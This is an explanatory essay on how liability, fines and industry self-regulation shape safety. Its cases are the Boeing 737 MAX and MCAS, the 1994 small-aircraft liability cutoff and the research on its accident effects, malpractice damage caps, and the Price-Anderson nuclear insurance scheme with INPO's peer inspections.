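Airlines would save money if 737 NG pilots could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Boeing made this a design objective. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million. Anything that looked like a new system threatened that objective, which was part of the reason managers turned down an additional airspeed indicator in 2013.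 Managers also kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with stock for keeping to the schedule.

These savings were small compared with what Boeing could lose. In January 2020, the company estimated that the grounding would cost $18.6 billion. Even the full Southwest discount was only about 2 percent of that. On that contract alone, avoiding simulator training made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 2 percentage points.

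Boeing was also large enough to pay for the harm, so it was not judgment-proof. The simple model of care would predict a cautious company, but the threat of huge losses does little to make people careful about a danger they don't know about, and Boeing's decision-makers did not know everything their staff knew. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House committee that when he approved the 2016 redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had failed to react in time.

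### Nineteen weeks of warning

Suspicion fell on MCAS almost immediately after the Lion Air crash. On November 7, 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer. A draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference. Three days later, after many airlines had asked for information, Boeing sent them a description of the software. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. At a tense meeting on November 27, Boeing told the American Airlines pilots' union that it would have a fix in perhaps six weeks.

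On December 3, FAA staff completed a forecast that if nobody fixed the software, a fleet of 4,800 airplanes would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, even with the emergency directive in force. The House committee put the fleet's life at 30 years, and Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) put it at about 45, so the forecast amounted to one crash every two or three years. Representative Peter DeFazio, who led the committee, said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer.

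The decision to keep flying looks less reckless given that the forecast covered decades and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. The 15 forecast crashes, spread evenly over 4,800 airplanes flying for 30 years, come to one per 9,600 airplane-years. A fleet of about 400 would fly about 230 airplane-years before July. By this rough arithmetic, the chance of another crash in that time was between 2 and 3 percent.

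That was still a great deal of risk for one known defect, and the estimate depended on 99 out of 100 pilots responding correctly. If the true figure were 90 out of 100, the chance of a crash before July would exceed 20 percent. Of the two crews that had already faced the failure, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot's help.

The FAA defended its decision by saying it had arranged with Boeing to tell crews how to respond. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*, an agency representative also said such analyses often overstate the danger. Experts convened by the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the method. The FAA declined to discuss the 2018 forecast with them, according to The Columbian.

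Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX airplanes between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the airplane after the Ethiopian crash. The FAA followed on March 13, 2019, three days after the crash.

### What Boeing paid

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States, and Boeing stopped building the airplane for several of those months. Boeing estimated the cost at $18.6 billion, which included compensation to airlines and extra production costs but not lost sales. In 2020, airlines canceled more than 600 MAX orders, though the pandemic would have caused many cancellations anyway.

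The main government penalties came later and were much smaller. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept its promises. Boeing later settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, and made a second deal with prosecutors in 2025.

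| Date | What Boeing agreed to pay or spend | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Criminal fine | $243.6 million |
| January 2021 | Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion |
| January 2021 | Fund for victims' families | $500 million |
| September 2022 | SEC penalty for misleading investors | $200 million |
| May 2025 | Second criminal fine | $243.6 million |
| May 2025 | Further money for families | $444.5 million |
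| May 2025 | Safety, quality and compliance work | $455 million |

The three fines add up to $687 million, less than 4 percent of Boeing's estimate of what the grounding cost. Boeing had already set aside the largest sum in the table, the compensation for airlines. The loss of business was a far stronger deterrent to other manufacturers than the fines.

Boeing has settled most of the families' lawsuits, usually for undisclosed amounts. In November 2021, it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and in return the families in that litigation gave up their claims to punitive damages. Juries in the remaining cases therefore decide only how much compensation to award. The first jury, in November 2025, awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. In the summer of 2026, another awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer, according to Law360's *Ill.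 Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

Insurance may cover part of the bill. Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row* describes an arbitration over coverage for the Ethiopian crash. Other claims are still open. In February 2026, the Supreme Court declined to stop a suit in which Southwest's pilots' union accuses Boeing of giving false assurances about the airplane's safety (Brill, 2026, *Justices Reject Boeing Bid To Weigh Union's 737 Max Suit*).

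### The criminal case after the door panel

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, the panel filling an unused doorway blew out of the Alaska Airlines MAX. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the panel to repair rivets and closed it without reinstalling the four bolts that held it in place. They had not recorded opening it, so inspectors had no reason to check it. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticized the FAA's supervision.

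That May, the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. The department's case chronology, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, lists the ground as Boeing's failure to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud, not the panel itself. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected to how the parties would choose an outside monitor and to how little say the court would have over the monitor.

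Under a new administration, the department changed course and signed a non-prosecution agreement on May 29, 2025, which spared Boeing a conviction and a trial. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal also let the company choose its own compliance consultant. The agreement's stated value was $1.1 billion, but only about a fifth was a new fine.

The families disagreed about the deal. About 30 asked Judge O'Connor to reject it, while prosecutors said the families of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or did not oppose the agreement, according to an earlier Fortune article (2025). O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. A lawyer for the objecting families wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that O'Connor thought the deal was against the public interest but saw no legal basis for blocking it.

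On March 31, 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel left the dismissal in place in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. It held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. Prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement. In April, the families asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

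### One pilot on trial

Prosecutors put only one person on trial over the MAX. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual. A grand jury indicted him for fraud in October 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury acquitted him after less than two hours.

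Boeing had admitted that two of its employees deceived the FAA, but the jury acquitted the only one who was tried. The two outcomes do not strictly conflict, because acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. MCAS was approved because knowledge was scattered among different people, and this also makes it hard to convict an individual. One person knew about the redesign, another dealt with the FAA, and a manager signed off without knowing the details. A company is easier to hold responsible because a court can attribute its employees' acts to it, but its shareholders then pay the penalty.

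Boeing's leaders lost relatively little. The board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. He later paid the SEC $1 million over misleading statements, without admitting wrongdoing. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting safety, and the directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million in a 2021 settlement. In the summer of 2026, a Delaware court dismissed a similar suit over the failures that led to the panel's loss, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

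Shareholders have also tried to recover their losses. In July 2026, an appeals court ruled that investors who accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before the blowout could not sue as a class (Reuters, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*, 2026). Investors who bought before the crashes chose to own Boeing and could in principle have pressed it to be safer, but they knew even less about MCAS than Teal did.

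### Did Boeing change?

Boeing fixed MCAS, which now compares both sensors and activates only once for each event, and MAX pilots train in a simulator. Boeing's board set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and forbidding them from interfering with employees who act for the agency. This suggests the consequences were large enough to change conduct, at least where investigators had found a specific fault.

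The factory's record is worse. In June 2018, before either crash, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the Renton factory, warned the head of the 737 program that schedule pressure was damaging quality. He suggested halting production, but Boeing kept increasing it. The panel that blew out left the same factory five years after his warning, and after the grounding, the fine and the new committee. When the FAA audited MAX production after the blowout, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. The audit is weak evidence of whether the factory had improved since 2018, because the factory was already in trouble when it was audited, but it does show that billions of dollars in losses had not produced reliable work.

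Employees acting for the FAA also continued to face pressure. In September 2025, the agency proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these representatives to approve a MAX the representative had found noncompliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

After the blowout, the FAA also imposed a more immediate sanction. In January 2024, it barred Boeing from raising MAX production above 38 airplanes a month. Boeing could not negotiate the limit away in court or pass the cost to an insurer, and every month of poor quality delayed revenue. In October 2025, after reviewing the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42. By then it had also begun letting Boeing issue some final safety certificates for individual airplanes again, a power it had taken away for the MAX in 2019.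 These decisions suggest that inspectors saw improvement, but they don't show how much of it came from the production limit rather than from new management or the criminal case, which Boeing also faced for most of that time.

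## Small aircraft after 1994: what happened when lawsuits over old planes ended

In 1994, Congress ended most claims against the maker of a small airplane once the airplane was 18 years old. Economists call this kind of change a natural experiment because it affects some cases and not others, and comparing the two groups gives an estimate of its effect. The effect of liability is easier to isolate here than at Boeing, which faced lawsuits, fines, canceled orders and a production limit within a few years. Nobody can say how much each of those changed Boeing's conduct.

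### Suits over decades-old airplanes

The law concerned general aviation, which is all civil flying outside the airlines, including weekend pilots, flight schools, crop sprayers and business jets. The main American makers, Cessna, Beech and Piper, had started in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Small airplanes last for decades, so owners were still flying thousands from the 1930s and 1940s, and no federal law had yet limited how long makers stayed liable for the planes they built.

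Suits became easier to win after 1963, when the California Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products and other states followed, though plaintiffs still had to prove the defect. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, cites an industry study in which the cost of claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986.

Federal investigators attributed only about 1 percent of general aviation accidents to defects in design or manufacture, according to *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005). Beech reviewed 203 crashes over four years and found that investigators had attributed none of them to such defects. It still spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim, and won most of them. AOPA's *Waypoints looking back* describes a $4.5 million suit against Cessna and its suppliers after a drunk pilot crashed. The suit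 took four years and settled for $50,000.

When a maker faces a legal bill of half a million dollars whether or not its design was at fault, it has little reason to design more carefully. It can reduce the bill only if its planes have fewer crashes overall, and pilots cause more than two-thirds of crashes.

Sales of new aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine airplanes in 1986 but still spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits over the next eight years. One suit involved a 47-year-old airplane. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

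The makers blamed liability for the collapse and said in 1987 that it cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each airplane they built. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) explains why critics distrust that figure. Most of the cost came from airplanes already in service, so when sales fell by 90%, the cost per new airplane would have risen tenfold even if total claims had stayed the same.

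The timing also counts against the makers' account, because shipments dropped sharply from 1980, several years before liability insurance became expensive. Fuel prices had jumped in 1979, a recession followed, and sales of boats and recreational vehicles fell steeply too. Buyers could choose from a glut of used airplanes, and Congress later repealed a tax credit that had favored new ones. Liability is unlikely to have started the slump, though it probably deepened it and made recovery harder.

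### The bargain of 1994

Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas, where much of the industry was based, first introduced a broad bill in 1986. It failed repeatedly until supporters cut it to one demand, an age limit on claims. Her former aide Ed Bolen recalled in AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) that the limit started at 12 years and went up to 15. Senator Howard Metzenbaum, a fierce opponent, then asked for 18. When the bill's backers objected that they had already raised the limit, he replied that he was compromising too, because his starting point was no limit at all.

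The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars suits against the maker over accidents that happen more than 18 years after an aircraft's first delivery. It covers aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers, unless they were flying a scheduled passenger service at the time of the accident. A replacement part has its own 18-year period.

There are four exceptions. The maker remains liable to people on the ground, to patients being flown for emergency treatment, and under any written warranty that lasts longer. It also loses its protection if it knowingly misled the FAA, or withheld required information from it, about something that contributed to the accident.

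The last exception makes a manufacturer's immunity depend on candor with the regulator, much as protected reporting does for pilots. In 1998, a 1976 Bell helicopter crashed and killed four people when part of its tail rotor failed. Bell had obtained the FAA's approval for a longer maintenance interval without mentioning at least five military crashes involving the same part. A California appeals court let the suit go ahead. The crash also weakens the main argument for the Act, that 18 years of flying would expose any flaw in a design.

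Pilots supported the bill, although it meant giving up their right to sue. Their association told Congress that 92 percent of them were in favor, because they thought lawsuits were making airplanes expensive and holding back new technology. The bill's exceptions protected patients and bystanders, who had not agreed to give up their right to sue, but not friends flying with the pilot, who had not agreed either.

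Cessna returned to piston-engine airplanes and built a factory for them in Kansas. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, and one large maker told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. GAO's panel of experts rated the Act as the biggest cause of the recovery, though the economy was also strong. Sales remained far below their 1978 level, and the average price of a new piston model rose 25 percent after inflation between 1994 and 1999.

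### When the maker and the pilot can both prevent a crash

The simple model of care, in which only the firm can prevent an accident, does not fit a small airplane. A pilot can cause or avoid a crash in one that the maker designed perfectly. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, use a model with two parties. (The same problem arises when someone misuses an AI model that its developer could have made harder to misuse.)

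The user chooses a level of care *e*, which includes training, maintenance and staying on the ground in bad weather. The maker chooses a level of care *q*, mostly in the design. The probability of no accident, Π, rises with both kinds of care. An accident causes a loss *L*. The maker bears a share *s* of it, between 0 and 1, and the user bears the rest, 1 − *s*. Care costs the user *g*(*e*) and the maker *C*(*q*).

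Each party adds care until a little more would cost as much as it saves. For the user, this happens when

Π_e(1 − *s*)*L* = *g*′(*e*).

Π_e is the gain in the chance of a safe outcome from a little more care by the user. Multiplying it by (1 − *s*)*L*, the part of the loss that the user would bear, gives the user's saving. The right-hand side, *g*′(*e*), is the cost of that extra care. The maker's condition has the same form:

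Π_q·*sL* = *C*′(*q*).

The socially best levels of care take the whole loss into account for both the user and the maker, so they satisfy Π_e*L* = *g*′(*e*) and Π_q*L* = *C*′(*q*). The user's condition matches the first equation only if *s* is 0, and the maker's matches the second only if *s* is 1.

Suppose an accident would cost $1 million and has a 10 percent chance of happening if nobody takes precautions. The maker and the user can each take four precautions, costing $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000. Each precaution lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which saves $10,000 in expected loss, so all eight are worth taking. But each party takes only the precautions that cost less than its own share of that $10,000.

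| Maker's share of the loss | Precautions by maker | Precautions by user | Chance of an accident | Precautions plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 6% | $80,000 |
| 70% | 3 | 1 | 6% | $74,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 6% | $72,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 6% | $80,000 |
| Best for society | 4 | 4 | 2% | $60,000 |

An even split costs the least of the four because both parties take their least expensive precautions, but they still skip half of the worthwhile ones. Changing the split to make one party more careful always makes the other less careful. On the user's side this is moral hazard, since a pilot who can recover a loss from Cessna has less reason to avoid it. A negligence rule can solve the problem if courts apply it accurately, because the maker takes care to avoid liability, and the user, who then bears the whole loss, takes care too.

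In this example the chance of an accident is the same under every split. With less symmetrical numbers, cutting the maker's liability could raise or lower that chance. Most changes in liability law are hard to interpret because both parties adjust at once, and the accident rate reflects only the net result.

### Turning 18

The 1994 Act avoids much of this difficulty. Makers had designed and built the exempted airplanes at least 18 years earlier, so the Act could not have affected how carefully they did so. The 18-year limit also came from political bargaining, and there is no engineering reason for an airplane to become safer at that age.

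Helland and Tabarrok linked the FAA's register of aircraft to official accident records from 1982 to 2003. The register held more than 210,000 general aviation aircraft. They drew a sample of 20,000, half of which had been in an accident, and weighted the results to reflect the true proportion, 13 percent. This gave them 367,176 aircraft-years, each of which is one airplane in one year.

Old airplanes differ from new ones in many ways, and flying was getting safer anyway, so the two economists tested whether the gap in accident rates between airplanes over and under 18 years old changed after 1994. They adjusted for the model, the year it was built, the calendar year and the usual effect of age. In their preferred calculation, the Act cut an airplane's yearly chance of an accident by 11.2 percent, from a base of about 7 in 1,000. In a separate test on airplanes that turned 18 after the Act,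 the chance fell by 11.6 percent. The final version, which Helland and Tabarrok published in 2012, raised the estimate to about 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

Two checks support the result. The economists found no fall in accidents when they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, and they found that the pattern changed most in 1994. A third check, which compared only airplanes aged 17 and 19, gave a similar drop of about 16 percent, but this could easily have been chance.

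The evidence on what pilots did differently is weaker. FAA surveys suggest that owners retired old airplanes sooner and that the share of hours flown at night fell by two-thirds. That drop is very large for a law that changed only who could sue, and the surveys end in 1996. The accident files record whether the crew wore seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the airplane inspected within the past year. But airplanes that crash are not typical, so the economists focused on accidents that officials blamed on weather alone, where the pilot's habits should matter less.

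In those accidents, seat-belt use in the exempted airplanes rose by about 5 percentage points after the Act, the filing of flight plans by 13 and recent inspections by 14. These comparisons were not adjusted for the calendar year, so they would also include any general trend toward wearing seat belts or filing flight plans. With that adjustment, a combined index of precautions rose by about 10 percent in the weather accidents, but by less than 2 percent in accidents of all kinds.

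Helland and Tabarrok expected the Act to have little effect on serious crashes, because pilots already had their own lives at stake. In the 2008 version of their paper, only minor accidents fell. These were 12 percent of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to account for the overall decline, which the economists themselves thought was too much. That version's estimate of 58 lives saved a year assumes that fatal crashes fell in proportion, which its own breakdown does not support. According to Tabarrok, the published version did find a decline in major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure.

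Other explanations could account for part of the fall. An owner who cannot sue the maker has less reason to report a minor accident, so the count could drop without anyone flying more safely. The 2008 paper does not test for this. Plaintiffs also turned to others who could still be sued. Rodriguez reports that insurance rates tripled for some repair shops and flight schools, which may have made those businesses more careful. If so, some of the improvement came because liability moved to people with more control over old airplanes, not because it was removed. The study also counts accidents per airplane, so part of the fall came from less flying.

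### The makers' side

The planes' designs were already fixed, so the study measures how careful users were and provides almost no evidence about whether makers would be as careful without liability. The model predicts that makers would be less careful unless something else kept them careful. Makers could still have changed what they did after the sale, for example by issuing fewer warnings about old models, but the estimate would not separate any such effect from the pilots' response.

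Even the airplanes designed after 1994 do not provide the missing test, because their makers still faced 18 years of liability. Those years matter most to a company choosing a design, since damages due later weigh less in the decision. At 5 percent interest, a dollar of damages due in 20 years costs only 38 cents today. Makers also still needed the FAA's approval for each design.

Some evidence suggests that heavy liability can make flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that it raised the price of new airplanes, so pilots kept flying old ones or built their own from kits, which crash more often. They estimate that between 1981 and 2000 the aging of the fleet made the accident rate 25 to 35 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, although the actual rate fell. They also blame liability for the whole 90 percent fall in sales.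 If fuel prices, the recession and the glut of used airplanes caused half of the aging, liability is responsible for only about half of the increase.

Liability may also discourage improvements. Unison Industries, which made ignition systems, told Congress that it had shelved an electronic version in the 1980s because a better product would help plaintiffs argue that the old one was defective. After the Act, it spent $3 million developing one. This account comes from a company that wanted less liability, but the incentive it describes is real. Under a rule that treats an improvement as evidence against earlier products, the firm with the most products in use takes the greatest legal risk by improving its designs.

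### Doctors and damage caps

Medicine is a more direct test of whether those who cause harm take less care when they face less liability. Doctors and hospitals can change their conduct at any time, and a patient under anesthetic can do little to prevent a mistake. Many American states have capped what juries can award in malpractice suits for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps on damages between 2003 and 2005. They compared the change in preventable harm to hospital patients in these states with the change in states that did not adopt caps at the time. They used a federal health agency's measures, which count adverse events that good care should usually prevent. Patient safety generally got worse after the caps, as deterrence theory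 predicts.

Other studies have found little effect. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. They concluded that liability in its current form improves the quality of care only modestly, if at all. Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black found no evidence that caps affect mortality.

Three facts help reconcile these results. Most hospital deaths have nothing to do with malpractice, so an increase in errors might not be visible in total mortality. A cap removes only part of the damages, and insurance pays most of the rest, so the doctor who made the mistake may hardly notice the difference. Courts also usually judge doctors by their profession's customary practice, and a cap reduces the damages for falling below that standard without changing the standard itself. Zabinski and Black's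 finding is the best evidence here that liability makes providers more careful, though it concerns five states that changed their laws at nearly the same time.

The evidence on driving is no clearer. According to an article in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent research, nearly a dozen studies of motor accidents have produced mixed results.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

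Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, concluded that for many widely sold products, the high legal costs of product liability outweigh its limited benefits. They argued that the threat of lawsuits may add little to safety because companies that hurt their customers lose sales and regulators often set safety standards, and they cited studies of several widely sold products in which liability had no significant effect on safety. They added that many victims can already recover much of their loss from their own insurance.

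Small aircraft fit this argument fairly well. The FAA approves every design, pilots know a lot about what they are buying, and Beech's legal bills show how much a maker can spend on lawyers in cases it wins. But the argument depends on how well the market and the regulator work. The FAA approved the 737 MAX without knowing how powerful its new software was, and the airlines that bought it knew even less.

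Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence fell far short of proving the claim. Finding no effect in a few industries does not show that none exists, especially when, as with small aircraft, researchers have never observed makers designing products without the prospect of lawsuits. Goldberg and Zipursky also argued that the critique ignored other benefits of liability. In their wider work, they treat lawsuits as a way for injured people to hold a wrongdoer to account, which has value even if it prevents no accidents. Polinsky and Shavell stood by their position in a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

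The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable for products that neither the market nor a regulator keeps safe. Their objection is strongest for familiar, closely regulated goods with informed buyers. It is weaker when a product is new, when customers can't easily see its dangers, or when it hurts people who aren't customers. The 1994 Act made a similar distinction when it let people on the ground keep their right to sue.

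## Nuclear power: shared insurance and inspection by rivals

In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the total that people living near an American nuclear plant can collect after an accident. They therefore have less protection than the 1994 Act left to people on the ground.

A government study that year estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could do $7 billion of property damage, but insurers were willing to cover only $60 million. Any reactor owner would therefore have been judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owed, and utilities and reactor makers did not want to risk bankruptcy by building reactors. The Act limited what the industry could lose and guaranteed victims a source of payment. The country now has 94 licensed power reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

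### Who pays after an accident

The company that operates a reactor takes on all liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, it must also give up most of its legal defenses, which makes its liability close to strict. Victims avoid a long fight over which supplier to blame, but suppliers have less to fear from selling faulty parts.

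The operator must buy as much private liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million for each site. A single pool of insurers sells it. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. Ordinary home and business policies exclude nuclear accidents.

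If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country pay equal shares of the rest. These charges are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current limits. The scheme covers 95 reactors, including one that has been retired.

| Source of money | Who pays | Calculation | Maximum |
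|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the plant that had the accident | One policy per site | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all covered reactors | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | The same owners | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.8 billion |
| Total for one accident | | | About $16.3 billion |

A company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. It would have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full charge would take nearly seven years, and some victims might wait that long. If the harm exceeds $16.3 billion, Congress has to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify a source for the money.

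No accident has yet required money from the second layer of coverage. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the most expensive accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Their adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and some families returned what they had not spent.

### The subsidy, and who has a reason to take care

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, since owners could owe the charge once for each damaged reactor. Victims would have to ask Congress for the other $42 billion.

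Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examined how the Act affects safety incentives, and in 1990 the same economists estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of generating electricity at a new plant.

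Most of the disagreement is about how likely a disaster is. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm, about $84 billion of it above the cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the expected harm above the cap is about $840,000 per reactor per year, and if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is $8.4 million.

The more important objection for safety is that owners who do not bear the full cost of an accident will take less care to prevent one. Sharing the charge reduces their incentive to do so more than the cap does, at least for accidents below $16.3 billion. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm outside the plant, and a repair would lower its yearly chance by 1 in 100,000. The repair is worth $100,000 a year to society. The plant's insurers, who would cover $500 million of the harm, would save $5,000 of this. The remaining $9.5 billion would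 be split equally among 95 reactors, at $100 million each, so a company that owned only this reactor would save $1,000. The owners of the other 94 would save $94,000 between them.

Defenders of the Act can point out that this $94,000 gives the other owners a strong joint interest in the repair, and that those owners understand reactors better than an ordinary insurer does. But an owner with a single reactor saves only $1,000 from a repair at someone else's plant, which is not enough to pay for an inspection. The owners needed an organization to act for all of them, but had none for more than 20 years.

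An owner does have other reasons to be careful. An accident could destroy the reactor, and the owner would have to clean up the site. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, about 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. The NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance for each reactor site.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

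On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core then melted, but very little radiation got out.

Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Its operators had also cut back the pumps but recovered in time. Nobody passed a clear warning to the people who needed it, as had also been the case before the Mount Weather crash.

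The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict federal rules. In December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Walter McCarthy, who ran the utility Detroit Edison, told other chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains that because electricity can come from other fuels, the public could insist on closing every nuclear plant after another accident. That threat explains McCarthy's remark better than retrospective premiums do, since these were at most $5 million per reactor at the time.

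In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO works while considering whether oil companies should copy it. INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other plants for that inspection alone and could not work for the company being inspected. (Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA, by contrast, were judging their own employer's work.) The team spent two weeks at the plant watching people work and also tested operators in a simulator, and the visitors took useful ideas home.

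INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down. About 40 percent got a 1, and no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives (26 in 2010) in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" and said nobody wanted his peers to see him as a poor performer.

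The grades also affected what owners paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that the plant owners own, is the only seller of the compulsory cleanup insurance. NEIL could look at the grades in INPO's office, and it charged highly rated plants less. An owner that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its insurance. INPO's grades met Shavell's condition for compulsory insurance because NEIL could tell from them how careful each owner was.

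Everything else about the inspections was confidential. At first INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, found the reports so tactful that they were hard to learn from, because chief executives were nervous about who might read them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, who later led INPO, said that discussion of problems became more open. INPO still told other plants what it had learned, without naming the plant where the problem arose. This confidentiality also means that neighbors and investors never see the grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

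### What happened at Peach Bottom

Embarrassment did not work on every company. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where employees were sleeping on the job. The inspectors kept returning, and INPO's president wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and met its chief executive. The company still did not fix the problems.

In March 1987, more than two years after the first report, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric proposed a recovery plan, but INPO convened a panel of industry executives that condemned it, and in 1988 the company's top managers lost their jobs. Safety and reliability improved under their successors.

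Peach Bottom shows the NRC's power at least as well as INPO's, though people in the industry remember it as proof of INPO's. INPO had no authority to close a plant and had failed to persuade the company by itself. An industry code with no sanctions behind it would have led to nothing more than the letters. But the NRC would have found it harder to change the management without INPO's panel, whose members Philadelphia Electric could not dismiss as outsiders.

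### How much safer the plants became

American reactors became far more reliable. Taylor and Wolak report that the fleet's average capacity factor, the electricity generated as a share of what running at full power all year would produce, rose from below 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns also became rarer. A 1996 study they cite found that this decline sped up after Three Mile Island and was largest at the plants that had performed worst. This pattern is consistent with INPO putting most of its pressure on weak performers, but those plants also had the most room to improve.

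INPO's own index of safety and performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025 and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

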